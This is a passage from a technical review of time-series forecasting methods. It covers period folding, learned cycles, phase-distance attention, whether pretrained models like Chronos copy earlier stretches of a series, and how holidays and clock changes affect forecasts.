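A test of different periods on ETTh1 also supports this. The average error was 0.394 for the correct period of 24 hours, 0.405 for a period of 6, 0.400 for 12 and 0.402 for 48. These differences are small, but none of the other periods is badly wrong, since each is a divisor or multiple of 24. A table folded every 12 hours has noon and midnight in the same column, and the weights can skip every other row. With a period of 48, each column holds only every second day, but the window reaches 24 hours to either side and can include the days between. A period of 25 would have been a harder test,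 because the hour of the day in each column would shift from row to row.

SparseTSF's shared weights carry over well between datasets with the same period. A model trained on ETTh2 had an average error of 0.401 on ETTh1, compared with 0.394 for one trained on ETTh1 itself. For PatchTST, a Transformer that applies attention to short segments of the history, training on ETTh2 instead of ETTh1 raised the error from 0.413 to 0.471.

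Lin and colleagues warn that SparseTSF does poorly with periods above about 100 steps. For example, a history of 720 hours contains only four complete weeks, so a weekly table would have just four rows. They also warn that the method can fold by only one period at a time.

Researchers are still developing the folding approach. *Times2D* (Nematirad, Pahwa and Natarajan, 2025) adds maps of the series' first and second derivatives to capture sudden changes and turning points. *Forecasting as Rendering* (2026) reports that accuracy drops significantly when its two-dimensional network is replaced by a linear layer or a small ordinary network that works on the unfolded series. That test both removes the fold and changes the type of network, so it doesn't measure the value of the fold alone.

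### Learning one shared cycle

CycleNet stores the repeating pattern as a list of numbers, $q_0, \dots, q_{p-1}$, with one number for each phase. The user supplies the cycle length $p$. The model subtracts the cycle from the history, forecasts what remains and adds the cycle back:

$$r_s = x_s - q_{s \bmod p}, \qquad \hat{x}_{t+h} = q_{(t+h) \bmod p} + f_h(r_{t-T+1}, \dots, r_t)$$

Here $s \bmod p$ is the phase of step $s$, and $f_h$ is a linear layer or a small network. All the $q$ values start at zero, and training adjusts them together with $f_h$. Each series in a dataset has its own cycle, but all the series share $f_h$.

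Suppose the model has learned the cycle 2, 6, 8, 4 for the town, and the fourth day begins with readings of 4 and 8. Both are 2 above the cycle, so the latest remainder is 2. If $f_h$ halves the remainder at each step, the forecasts are $8 + 1 = 9$ for the afternoon and $4 + 0.5 = 4.5$ for the evening.

When $f_h$ is linear with weights $w_{hj}$, we can rearrange the formula to see what the cycle contributes. Write $x_j$ for the $j$-th value in the history and $q_{(j)}$ for the cycle value at its phase. Leaving out the constant, the forecast is

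$$\sum_j w_{hj}\,x_j + \Big[q_{(t+h) \bmod p} - \sum_j w_{hj}\,q_{(j)}\Big]$$

The bracket depends only on the phase, so the learned cycle gives a linear layer a different constant for each hour of the day or week, much like the indicator variables described earlier. An ordinary linear layer has one constant per output, so only the values in the history can show whether its target falls on a Friday or a Saturday.

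This suggests the cycle should help most when the history is shorter than the period. Lin and colleagues tested CycleNet with a linear layer, using 96 steps of history to forecast the next 96, and their results fit this prediction.

| Dataset | Cycle length (steps) | Cycles in the history | Error without the cycle | Error with the cycle | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 168 | 0.6 | 0.197 | 0.142 | 28% |
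| Traffic | 168 | 0.6 | 0.645 | 0.480 | 26% |
| Solar power | 144 | 0.7 | 0.286 | 0.208 | 27% |
| ETTm1 | 96 | 1 | 0.351 | 0.325 | 7% |
| ETTh1 | 24 | 4 | 0.384 | 0.377 | 2% |

The datasets also differ in other ways, such as how strongly they repeat, but the results on Electricity alone give similar evidence. With a 24-hour cycle, which matches the data's daily period, the error was 0.195, almost the same as without a cycle. The linear layer could already find the daily pattern in four days of history, so nearly all the benefit came from the weekly cycle. With two weeks (336 hours) of history, the learned cycle reduced the error averaged over four horizons by only 6 per cent, from 0.167 to 0.157.

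A wrong cycle length usually did little harm. On solar power, where a day has 144 ten-minute steps, a length of 168 gave an error of 0.289, compared with 0.286 without a cycle. When the length doesn't match, each position in the cycle gets values from every part of the day, so the average is nearly the same at every position. The largest increase in error was on ETTh1, where a weekly cycle raised it from 0.384 to 0.395.

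Lin and colleagues also added a weekly cycle to more complex models, again with 96 hours of history. One of these, iTransformer, applies attention between series instead of between time steps. Each cell gives the mean squared error first without the cycle, then with it.

| Base model | Electricity, 96 hours ahead | Electricity, 720 hours | Traffic, 96 hours | Traffic, 720 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
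| Two-layer network | 0.175 → 0.136 | 0.240 → 0.212 | 0.500 → 0.458 | 0.542 → 0.502 |
| DLinear | 0.195 → 0.143 | 0.243 → 0.204 | 0.649 → 0.506 | 0.646 → 0.545 |
| PatchTST | 0.168 → 0.136 | 0.233 → 0.211 | 0.436 → 0.438 | 0.499 → 0.509 |
| iTransformer | 0.148 → 0.136 | 0.225 → 0.194 | 0.395 → 0.415 | 0.467 → 0.491 |

On Electricity, the first three models and iTransformer all end up between 0.136 and 0.143 at the short horizon, so the cycle largely removes the differences between them. On Traffic, the cycle raised the squared error of PatchTST and iTransformer but lowered their absolute error. Lin and colleagues attribute this to extreme readings. The cycle is close to a historical average, which a few extreme values can distort, and squared error weights such values heavily.

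CycleNet's cycle stays fixed after training, so the model can't follow a rhythm whose length changes, such as a heartbeat. Lin and colleagues also think learning a yearly cycle might take decades of data.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *FreqCycle*, build on the same idea. Their model also needs a cycle length from the user. Before adding the cycle to the forecast, it passes the cycle through a filter:

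$$c' = \text{FFT}^{-1}\big(\theta \odot \text{FFT}(c)\big)$$

FFT is the Fourier transform, which splits the cycle $c$ into waves. Training sets a multiplier in $\theta$ for each wave, so the filter can keep slow waves and weaken fast ones. For example, if the cycle is the sum of a slow wave of height 3 and a fast wave of height 1, multipliers of 1 and 0.2 leave heights of 3 and 0.2. A second part of the model forecasts the remainder. It cuts the remainder into short segments and applies a Fourier transform to each, which helps it pick up brief fluctuations.

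With 96 steps of history and a horizon of 96, removing the filtered cycle raised the error from 0.438 to 0.501 on Traffic and from 0.159 to 0.179 on a weather dataset. The error rose less on the two transformer datasets, from 0.369 to 0.375 on ETTh1 and from 0.282 to 0.292 on ETTh2. As with CycleNet, the error rose more where the cycle is longer than the history. This is true of the weekly cycle in Traffic and the daily cycle in the weather data, which has 144 steps a day, while the history for the transformer data covers four full days. On ETTh2, replacing the part that handles brief fluctuations with a small ordinary network raised the error to 0.302, more than removing the cycle did.

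For series with both daily and weekly cycles, Zhang and colleagues offer a larger version, MFreqCycle. It has a separate module for each cycle and combines the modules' forecasts using learned weights.

### Attention by distance in phase

A clock face gives a better measure of distance between hours than a calendar does. One in the morning is two hours from eleven at night, although the two are 22 hours apart within the same day. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PHAT*, use this distance to control attention. For phases $m$ and $n$ in a period of $p$ steps, it is

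$$\delta_{mn} = \min\{(m-n) \bmod p,\; (n-m) \bmod p\}$$

PHAT estimates the main periods of each series with a Fourier transform and rounds them to the nearest whole number. It groups series with the same period and allows interaction only within a group, so series with daily and weekly periods don't mix. A linear layer then converts each history to the length of the forecast, and the model folds the result into a table according to the period. Attention works along both the rows and columns of this table, with one part comparing the same phase in different periods and the other comparing different phases.

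The second part depends on phase distance. Every phase $n$ gets a score $\zeta_n$, which the logistic function $\sigma$ turns into a number between 0 and 1. Before the model rescales the weights to add up to 1, the weight of phase $n$ is

$$u_n = \sigma(\zeta_n)\prod_{s\,:\,\delta_{ms} < \delta_{mn}} \big(1 - \sigma(\zeta_s)\big)$$

The product runs over all the phases closer to $m$, so a close phase with a high score leaves little weight for the phases beyond it. The model also calculates a second set of weights in the opposite order, starting from the most distant phase, and subtracts a fraction $\Lambda$ of this second set from the first.

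In the town, the morning and evening are each one step from the night, and the afternoon is two steps away. If all the scores are zero, every $\sigma$ is 0.5. With $\Lambda = 0.5$, the weights for the night are as follows.

| Phase | Distance from night | First set | Second set | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Morning | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Afternoon | 2 | 0.06 | 0.47 | −0.18 |
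| Evening | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

Ordinary attention weights can't be negative, so they can't directly use a past value with its sign reversed. PHAT can, which suits a series like the town's, where the correlation at half a day was −0.77. The built-in order suits winter electricity demand less well. That demand peaks in both the morning and the evening, so hours far apart in phase can have similar values. Training can partly correct this by giving nearby phases low scores or by reducing $\Lambda$.

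Ma and colleagues removed parts of this mechanism in turn. The table gives mean squared errors for forecasts 96 steps ahead on the transformer data and 24 steps ahead on ILI (weekly records of influenza-like illness) and NASDAQ (daily stock data).

| Version | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | ILI | NASDAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.361 | 0.287 | 1.318 | 0.416 |
| Without negative weights | 0.363 | 0.297 | 1.485 | 0.427 |
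| Without the phase-distance terms | 0.368 | 0.309 | 1.560 | 0.420 |

Removing the phase-distance terms raised the error by 18 per cent on ILI, 8 per cent on ETTm1 and 2 per cent on ETTh1. The ILI record has only 966 weeks, so the ILI result rests on little test data. On ETTh1, the initial linear layer may already capture most of the daily pattern. Negative weights also helped on NASDAQ, where Ma and colleagues found no period, so the benefit of these weights can't come entirely from periodicity.

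Errors were also clearly higher when Ma and colleagues removed the groups and treated each series independently. They conclude that mixing series with different periods makes forecasting harder. But this version has no interaction between series, so the result could equally mean that series with the same period help predict each other. A better test would let all the series interact regardless of period.

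### Is it better to supply the period or estimate it?

Ma and colleagues compared their model with earlier ones on data with clear, unclear and mixed periods. They made the mixed series by joining alternate quarters of ETTh1 and ETTm1, so the daily cycle switches between 24 and 96 steps. The table gives mean absolute errors averaged over four horizons, and the ETTh column averages ETTh1 and ETTh2.

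| Model | Source of the period | ETTh | ILI | NASDAQ | Mixed series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseTSF | User | 0.400 | 1.556 | 0.858 | 0.339 |
| CycleNet | User | 0.412 | 0.971 | 0.747 | 0.310 |
| TimesNet | Fourier transform | 0.438 | 0.933 | 0.687 | 0.376 |
| PHAT | Fourier transform | 0.400 | 0.758 | 0.646 | 0.243 |

SparseTSF matched PHAT on the hourly transformer data, where the user can easily supply the right period. It did much worse on ILI and NASDAQ, because it has little other information to use when values at the same phase in earlier periods are poor predictors. TimesNet estimates the period, but on the mixed series it had a larger error than both models with a fixed period. That test is easier for the fixed-period models than it first appears, because a length of 96 is a multiple of 24 and so fits both halves of the series. PHAT's lead there could also come from other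 parts of its design.

When data has a known daily or weekly period, supplying that period is simpler than estimating it and avoids the rounding errors of a Fourier estimate. Estimation makes more sense for a large collection of series whose periods differ or are unknown, provided the history covers several cycles.

Benchmark scores don't improve steadily as the periodic parts of the models become more elaborate. Lin et al. and Zhang et al. report the following mean squared errors for models given 96 hours of history, averaged over forecast horizons from 96 to 720 hours.

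| Model | Year | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoformer | 2021 | 0.227 | 0.628 |
| DLinear | 2023 | 0.212 | 0.625 |
| TimesNet | 2023 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
| iTransformer | 2024 | 0.178 | 0.428 |
| CycleNet with a two-layer network | 2024 | 0.168 | 0.472 |
| FreqCycle | 2026 | 0.168 | 0.448 |

On Electricity, FreqCycle only matches the CycleNet result from two years earlier. On Traffic, iTransformer, which has no periodic part, has the lowest squared error, although FreqCycle has a lower absolute error (0.261 against 0.282). Lin and colleagues attribute iTransformer's advantage to the links between roads. Traffic at one sensor affects later readings at its neighbours, and a model that forecasts each sensor separately can't use that information, however well it models the weekly cycle.

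## Do pretrained forecasting models copy earlier stretches of a series?

A pretrained forecasting model is a network trained on many series and then applied to new ones without further training. At least one, Amazon's Chronos, often forecasts by finding an earlier stretch that resembles the most recent one and repeating what followed it. Several others copy less faithfully, and their forecasts tend to flatten towards the mean. The evidence on whether the newest models copy is indirect.

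### Forecasting an unfamiliar series

A linear layer trained on road traffic has large weights at lags of a day and a week because traffic repeats at those intervals. A pretrained model uses the same weights for hourly traffic, monthly sales and heartbeats, so it must infer the useful lags from the input history. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, which *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes as adapting to a task through the supplied context without changing the model's parameters.

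Chronos handles a series the way a language model handles text. It rescales the history, sorts the values into a fixed set of bins and gives each bin a token. If the bins were 0.1 wide, 0.52 and 0.57 would become the same token. The network calculates a probability for every bin, draws one as the next value, adds it to the history and repeats the process. Many such runs give a range of possible futures, and their median can serve as a single forecast.

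Among other models, Google's TimesFM takes in *patches*, short runs of consecutive values, and predicts numbers directly. *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning* (2026) also describes Lag-Llama, which receives lagged values as extra inputs and so has less need to search the series for them.

### Copying as an algorithm

Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, turned the behaviour they had seen in Chronos into an algorithm that needs no training. It takes a history $x_1, \dots, x_L$ and a query length $D$:

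1. Take the last $D$ values as the query.
2. Measure the Euclidean distance between the query and every earlier run of $D$ values that ends at step $L-D$ or before.
3. Find the closest run and call its last step $s$.
4. Copy everything after it, $x_{s+1}, \dots, x_L$, as the forecast. If the horizon is longer than that, repeat the copied stretch.

The invented town's twelve readings were 2, 6, 8, 4, then 3, 5, 9, 3, then 1, 6, 8, 5. With $D = 2$, the query is (8, 5), the readings from the last afternoon and evening. These are the three runs closest to it.

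| Run | Last step | Squared distance | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4 (day 1) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 9, 3 (day 2) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 6, 8 (day 1) | 3 | 13 | 4 |

The algorithm selects the first run, so it copies steps 5 to 12. Its forecast is 3, 5, 9, 3 for the fourth day and 1, 6, 8, 5 for the fifth. A query of four values gives the same match.

Writing $m = L - s$ for the distance to the match, the forecast for the next $m$ steps is

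$$\hat{x}_{L+h} = x_{L+h-m}$$

This is a seasonal naive forecast whose period comes from the data instead of the user. Here the period is eight steps, or two days, because the third day ended more like the first than the second.

If a series is exactly periodic and the query is long enough to identify the phase, the query's perfect matches are all a whole number of periods back. In the quarterly series 5, 5, 5, 10 from earlier, a single 5 is too short a query, but any three consecutive values are enough.

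Noise limits the method as it limits any copying. If the noise is independent from one value to the next, the closest match is close partly by chance, and the values that follow it are as noisy as any others.

Older methods that retrieve similar stretches reduce this noise by averaging over several matches. Zhang and Gilpin show that parroting is the limiting case of an average that weights each run in proportion to $\exp(-d_s^2/2b^2)$, where $d_s$ is the run's distance from the query. As the width $b$ shrinks to zero, all the weight goes to the closest run. For the town, $b^2 = 2$ gives the three runs in the table weights of about 70, 26 and 3 per cent, and the forecast for the next night is 2.5 instead of 3.

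### A test on chaotic systems

Zhang and Gilpin tested parroting on 135 chaotic systems, which are sets of equations whose solutions never repeat exactly but keep returning close to earlier states. The interval between similar states varies, so a fixed period is of little use. Small errors also grow exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 in each *Lyapunov time*. The test used 30 points per Lyapunov time.

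For each system, they drew 20 trajectories from random starting conditions, gave each model 512 points and had it forecast the next 300, or ten Lyapunov times. Parroting had lower errors than all six pretrained models: Chronos, its successor Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Time-MoE, Moirai and DynaMix, a recurrent network pretrained on chaotic systems. The table covers the four models for which they also list results with noise added. "Valid time" is the number of Lyapunov times a forecast stays close to the truth, and the absolute error is for one Lyapunov time ahead on series with a standard deviation of 1.

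| Method | Valid time, no noise | Valid time, 10% noise | Absolute error, no noise | Absolute error, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parroting | 2.15 | 1.04 | 0.233 | 0.286 |
| Chronos | 1.68 | 0.89 | 0.297 | 0.366 |
| TimesFM | 1.07 | 0.89 | 0.440 | 0.455 |
| Time-MoE | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.377 | 0.415 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.491 | 0.509 |

Ten per cent noise halved parroting's valid time and removed most of its lead on that measure. Electricity demand and sales data are noisier than simulated data, so the noise-free results don't reliably show how well copying would forecast demand or sales.

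The ranking was less one-sided on measured data. For electrocardiograms, parroting had the lowest absolute error over 50 steps (0.624, against 0.684 for Moirai and 0.873 for Chronos), but Moirai had the lowest squared error (0.851 against 0.916). A copied heartbeat that is slightly early or late produces large errors at its peak, and squaring gives those errors more weight. For 28 coupled electronic circuits, parroting had an absolute error of 0.083, against 0.111 for Chronos.

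Parroting kept improving with more history because a longer history is more likely to contain a close match. Zhang and Gilpin show that the distance to the best match shrinks roughly as $L^{-1/d}$, where $L$ is the length of the history and $d$ is the dimension of the set of states the system visits. If $d = 2$, halving the distance takes four times as much history. Chronos can use at most 512 points, so its accuracy levelled off there. Chronos beat parroting on short histories, partly because it can continue a local trend, so copying can't be its only method.

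When a copying algorithm outperforms these models, it is, if anything, evidence that most of them fail to use repetitions in the history, not that they copy. The case that Chronos copies rests on forecasts that visibly retrace an earlier stretch. In Zhang and Gilpin's example, which uses the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of convection, Chronos's forecast followed the values that came after an earlier stretch similar to the most recent one, and it was accurate. The other models underestimated the swings, often by settling quickly near the mean.

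### Induction heads

Language models contain a circuit that does something similar with words. An *induction head* is a part of an attention layer that continues repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A has just appeared again, the head raises the probability of B. These heads develop during ordinary training rather than being built in.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why the circuit takes two attention layers. Suppose the tokens so far are 3, 5, 9, 3, 5. In the first layer, each position copies the token before it, so the position holding 9 also records the 5 that precedes it. In the second layer, the last position, which holds a 5, attends to the position with that record and copies the 9 as the prediction. A single layer can't do this because the position holding 9 starts with no information about the 5 before it.

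There is strong evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning in small networks that consist only of attention layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that removing the heads demonstrates this effect, and that they appear abruptly in training just as in-context learning improves. It adds that the mechanism is more complex in larger models. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) compared removing the strongest induction heads with removing the same number of random heads in four larger language models. In 13 of 16 comparisons, removing the induction heads caused a larger drop in the probability of correctly continuing a repeated sequence. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how directly the heads contribute to in-context learning in general.

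The link between induction heads and forecasting is an inference. Zhang and Gilpin point out that parroting also copies and pastes, except that it matches several values in a row. They suggest that a combination of induction heads could produce it, which would help explain why language models trained only on text can forecast time series. But they didn't look for such heads in Chronos or remove any to see whether the copying stopped.

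Finding a head with the right pattern wouldn't be enough either, because information can be present in a network without driving its output. In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) examined another model, Toto, which forecasts measurements from computer systems. They fitted a linear regression to estimate from Toto's internal state how bursty the coming values would be. When they blended in the internal state from a burstier series, the regression's estimate rose as intended, but Toto's forecasts did not become consistently burstier.

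Attention can also learn more than copying one stretch. In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) trained small two-layer Transformers on one chaotic system and tested them on another. The predicted probabilities resembled a count of how often each short sequence in the history led to each next value. In the quarterly series 5, 5, 5, 10, such a count gives a 5 after a 5 two-thirds of the time, while parroting with a query of one value copies what followed a single earlier 5. As the history got longer, the networks' long-run error also fell at about the rate expected from counting. These networks are far smaller than Chronos, so Chronos may not have learned the same method.

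### Why Chronos copies more than Chronos-Bolt

Chronos-Bolt and Chronos use the same type of Transformer and are similar in size and training data, but Chronos-Bolt did worse on every measure in the table above. Yu and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon, traced the difference to three design choices.

First, Chronos turns values into tokens by sorting them into bins, and it learns a separate vector for each bin. Neighbouring bins need not have similar vectors. Chronos-Bolt instead passes values through a continuous function, so close values get close vectors. Slightly different values therefore have more distinct vectors in Chronos, which makes it easier for attention to pick out one precise match. When Yu and colleagues gave both models a sine wave, Chronos concentrated its attention on the points in earlier periods that corresponded to the value it was about to predict. Chronos-Bolt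 spread its attention across the whole history, and its forecast had small but visible errors.

The comparison used a version of Chronos-Bolt trained to read one value at a time, so patches can't explain the difference. But the two models had different training losses, so the tokens may not account for all of it.

The second choice is patch size. The standard Chronos-Bolt reads 16 values at a time, so its patches may not line up with the period. In hourly data with a daily cycle, patches start at midnight, 4 p.m., 8 a.m. and then midnight again, 48 hours after the first. The most recent earlier patch that covers the same hours of the day is therefore two days back, and for a weekly cycle the nearest match is two weeks back. Patches of eight hours would line up every day.

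Yu and colleagues measured this effect on more than 10,000 series from the training data of Chronos. They took the last 64 values of each series and searched for the best match among earlier stretches that began at a patch boundary. As the patches got longer, the best matches generally got worse.

Large patches also bias the model towards slow waves. The standard Chronos-Bolt lost the faster part of $\sin(8t) + \sin(117t)$ but did much better on $\sin(8t) + \sin(128t)$. Its attention mostly followed the slow wave. With 128, the fast wave completes exactly 16 cycles for each slow one, so stretches that match on the slow wave also match on the fast one. With 117, it completes about 14.6 cycles, so the fast wave no longer lines up. This bias is useful when the fast movements are only noise, because larger patches help filter them out.

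Another problem in Chronos-Bolt comes from a special token at the end of the history that gathers overall information. This information leaks back into earlier positions and disturbs the periodic pattern there. When Yu and colleagues blocked the leak, the encoder preserved the pattern much better.

The third choice is the training loss. Chronos learns to assign probabilities to bins, while Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM learn to minimise the distance between forecast and outcome. Suppose the next value is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A forecast of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, while a forecast of 0 or 1 has an expected squared error of 0.5. A model trained on squared error therefore learns to forecast 0.5, a value that never occurs. In tests on a random series of zeros and ones, the forecasts from TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt moved towards 0.5, while Chronos forecast 0 or 1.

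A model that commits to one outcome preserves the shape of a series but can also reproduce its random irregularities. When Yu and colleagues added occasional random spikes to a sine wave, Chronos sometimes predicted a spike, while Chronos-Bolt generally didn't.

### A rising swing in place of a shrinking one

Copying fails badly when an earlier stretch resembles the recent values but was followed by a different pattern. Yu and colleagues built a wave whose swings grow until the middle of the history and then shrink. The small swings at the end resemble those at the beginning, which came before larger ones. Chronos attended to that early stretch and forecast growing swings, although the true ones kept shrinking. Chronos-Bolt attended mostly to the recent past and forecast the decline roughly correctly.

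The parroting algorithm makes the same mistake. If successive swings have heights of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, a query of the last swing matches the first, so the algorithm forecasts a height of 2. A query of the last two swings does no better, because the closest pair to (2, 1) that the algorithm may use is (1, 2), which leads to a forecast of 3.

Yu and colleagues then removed the growing half of the history. With no misleading stretch to copy, Chronos attended to recent values and forecast the decline about as well as Chronos-Bolt. This is better evidence of copying than a plot of attention weights, because changing the history changed the forecast as expected if Chronos had been copying. It is a single constructed example, but it suggests that Chronos can follow a changing swing and copies an earlier stretch instead when it finds a match.

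A small change to the algorithm would let it adjust what it copies. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, simplified the pretrained model DynaMix until little more than one formula remained:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = x_{s+1} + \alpha\,(x_t - x_s)$$

Here $x_s$ is the past state closest to the present one, and the model searches for it again at every step. Suppose the present value is 10 and the closest past value is 9, which was followed by 12. With $\alpha = 0$ the model copies the 12 as its forecast, while with $\alpha = 1$ it forecasts 13, because it adds the earlier rise of 3 to the present value.

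If the match is always one period back, this is the seasonal autoregression from earlier with $\Phi = 1$ and $\phi = \alpha$. If $\alpha$ is also 1, it is the airline model without its error terms.

Hemmer and colleagues prove that with $\alpha = 0$ every forecast eventually repeats a cycle taken from the history, so pure copying cannot generate chaos. They also fitted $\alpha$ to 54 chaotic systems. Minimising the one-step-ahead error mostly gave values below 1, which are closer to copying, while matching the systems' long-run behaviour gave values of about 1.01. Training a model to predict the next step may therefore push it towards copying even when the series doesn't truly repeat.

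### Periodic patterns outside the training data

Continuing a repetition is easier than working out an unfamiliar periodic rule. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, tested small Transformers on sequences of digits. The Transformers used rotary position encoding, which makes the attention score depend on the distance between two positions, unlike the content attention in Cinar and colleagues' recurrent networks. With this encoding, they could continue sequences with a single fixed period that they hadn't seen in training. They failed when the values doubled from one period to the next, which is an extreme form of the growing seasonal swings in the airline data.

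In the main test, the prompt contained two repeating sequences, and the network had to add them digit by digit, keeping only the last digit of each sum. For example, adding the repeating sequences 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2 gives 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5. Training covered periods from 4 to 14 but left out combinations in which both periods were between 8 and 11.

Accuracy was 94.7 per cent on combinations of periods used in training, 29.8 per cent on combinations omitted from training, and 22.6 per cent when a period lay outside the training range. Training on a narrower, denser range of periods, with a smaller gap, raised accuracy on the omitted combinations to 56.5 per cent but left accuracy outside the range almost unchanged at 22.7 per cent. Increasing the number of layers from three to seven raised these two accuracies to 57.2 and 32.7 per cent.

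These results are less relevant to forecasting than they might seem, because the prompt never contains the answer, whereas a forecaster usually sees the combined series. The sum of patterns with periods of 8 and 11 repeats every 88 steps, so a model that has seen a little more than 88 steps can copy the rest without separating the two patterns. The daily and weekly cycles in electricity demand are even easier to copy, because together they repeat every 168 hours, which is just the weekly period. Copying fails when the history is shorter than the combined period. The model then has to separate the patterns, which is closer to the task these networks failed.

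### Do the newest models still copy?

Pretrained forecasting models other than the original Chronos probably copy to some extent, but nobody has shown this as clearly for them. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (2026) describes the current models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3, as Transformers that read patches. By the reasoning of Yu and colleagues, reading patches makes exact matching harder for these models than it was for the original Chronos.

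In *Noise Titration* (2026), Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-Bolt did far worse than a specialised model on chaotic series, but the gap was much smaller on other series. The paper calls this consistent with context parroting, in which a model copies earlier stretches of the series. This is weak evidence of copying, since almost any method forecasts regular series better. The paper also found that TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt drifted towards the mean at longer horizons, which is the opposite of copying. Hemmer and colleagues write that most pretrained models either settle at a constant value or cycle through the history.

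The training data could also explain good forecasts of periodic series. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the data behind Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 are skewed towards cyclical patterns. A model could have learned from such data what daily and yearly cycles usually look like, which would let it forecast them without copying an earlier stretch of the series.

A model that copies earlier stretches well should forecast a clean wave accurately. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on 28 kinds of artificial series, including sine, square and sawtooth waves. Chronos-2 was the most reliable and forecast many of them successfully. But across the trend and periodic series, all three models' forecasts tended towards the historical mean. On a scale where 0.5 means no such tendency, Moirai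 scored 0.80, Chronos-2 0.69 and Toto 0.66. These scores combine trends with waves, so they don't show how strong the tendency is on waves alone.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues also tested whether Chronos-2 can copy from a second series at a fixed lag. Water levels at one gauge on the Delaware River follow those at a second gauge, 100 miles away, by about 14 hours. With data from the second gauge, DLinear, the simple linear model from the previous section, learned this lag and its error fell by 24 per cent (from 8.82 to 6.69). Chronos-2 had the lower error without the second gauge, but adding it reduced that error by only 6 per cent (from 7.16 to 6.74).

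Yu and colleagues' growing and shrinking wave would be a more direct test of copying in the new models. If Chronos-2 or TimesFM-3 forecast growing swings from the full history, but shrinking swings after the early half was removed, that would be good evidence that the model still copies.

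## What happens when the interval or the pattern changes?

A forecast that relies on a fixed lag can go wrong in four ways. A holiday can move, as Good Friday did from 6 April in 2007 to 21 March in 2008. The daily pattern can change while the interval stays at 24 hours, as in California since solar power began to spread there around 2012. People can drop their routines, as in France in March 2020. The cycle can also change length. One sunspot cycle lasted 9.9 years, from 1986 to 1996, and the next lasted 12.3.

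### Holidays, paydays and clock changes

Many recurring events follow a rule but don't fall a fixed number of days apart. In Saudi Arabia, Ramadan began on 1 March 2025 and on 18 February 2026, 354 days later, because the Islamic year is about 11 days shorter than the solar year. Someone paid on the 25th of each month waits 28 days between the February and March paydays in most years, but 31 days between March and April. *Long, multiple and non-periodic seasonal cycles* suggests using demand on the previous payday as a model input, however many days ago that was.

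Suppose demand in Great Britain is 40 gigawatts (GW) on an ordinary Friday in early spring and 34 GW on Good Friday. A forecaster predicts demand by copying the value from 364 days earlier, which falls on the same weekday.

| Day to forecast | Day copied | Forecast (GW) | Actual (GW) | Error (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2008, Good Friday | 23 March 2007, ordinary Friday | 40 | 34 | +6 |
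| 4 April 2008, ordinary Friday | 6 April 2007, Good Friday | 34 | 40 | −6 |

The moved holiday causes two errors, one on the new date and one on the old. Matching by event removes both in this example. For Good Friday 2008, the forecaster uses the value from 350 days earlier, which was Good Friday 2007. For 4 April 2008, they use the value from 357 days earlier, which was an ordinary Friday. With real data, matching would only reduce the errors, because demand on the same holiday differs from year to year.

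In *Short-term Forecasting of Anomalous Load Using Rule-based Triple Seasonal Methods*, Arora and Taylor (2014) built this kind of matching into models of half-hourly British electricity demand. The models have daily, weekly and annual terms, and on special days a rule sets how far back the annual term looks. For most of the models, the best rule also required the Easter being forecast and the past Easter used for it to fall on the same side of the spring clock change, since the daily pattern can shift noticeably when the clocks change. For Good Friday 2008, that meant going back to Good Friday 2005 (25 March).

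This rule roughly halved the percentage error on special days for three of the four types of model, although the test year had only 18 such days. Copying the same holiday from the year before did much worse than the best models, so event matching works better as part of a model than alone. The rules change the lag only on special days, so they don't correct the second error in the table.

A clock change alters the correct daily lag for one day and the correct weekly lag for one week. British clocks went forward on Sunday 29 March 2026, so that day had 23 hours. Nine that morning came 23 hours after nine on Saturday, and a 24-hour lag used the value from eight on Saturday instead. If demand rises by 3 GW between eight and nine, copying that value gives a forecast 3 GW too low. For the week after the change, the correct weekly lag is 167 hours. When the clocks go back in autumn, the correct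 daily and weekly lags are 25 and 169 hours.

Forecasters often edit the data so that every day has 24 values. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) interpolates the missing hour in March and averages the two versions of the repeated hour in October. *Quantile Regression for Qualifying Match of GEFCom2017 Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (2018) describes a similar adjustment as standard. The 2024 paper leaves temperature unadjusted, which makes sense because clock changes shift when people use electricity but don't affect the weather.

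The right calendar for choosing past values depends on what causes the pattern. *TSSM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts weather from readings at the same month, day and hour in earlier years. This suits temperature, which follows the Sun, but it would miss patterns tied to Easter, whose date changes from year to year.

### What holiday indicators cost

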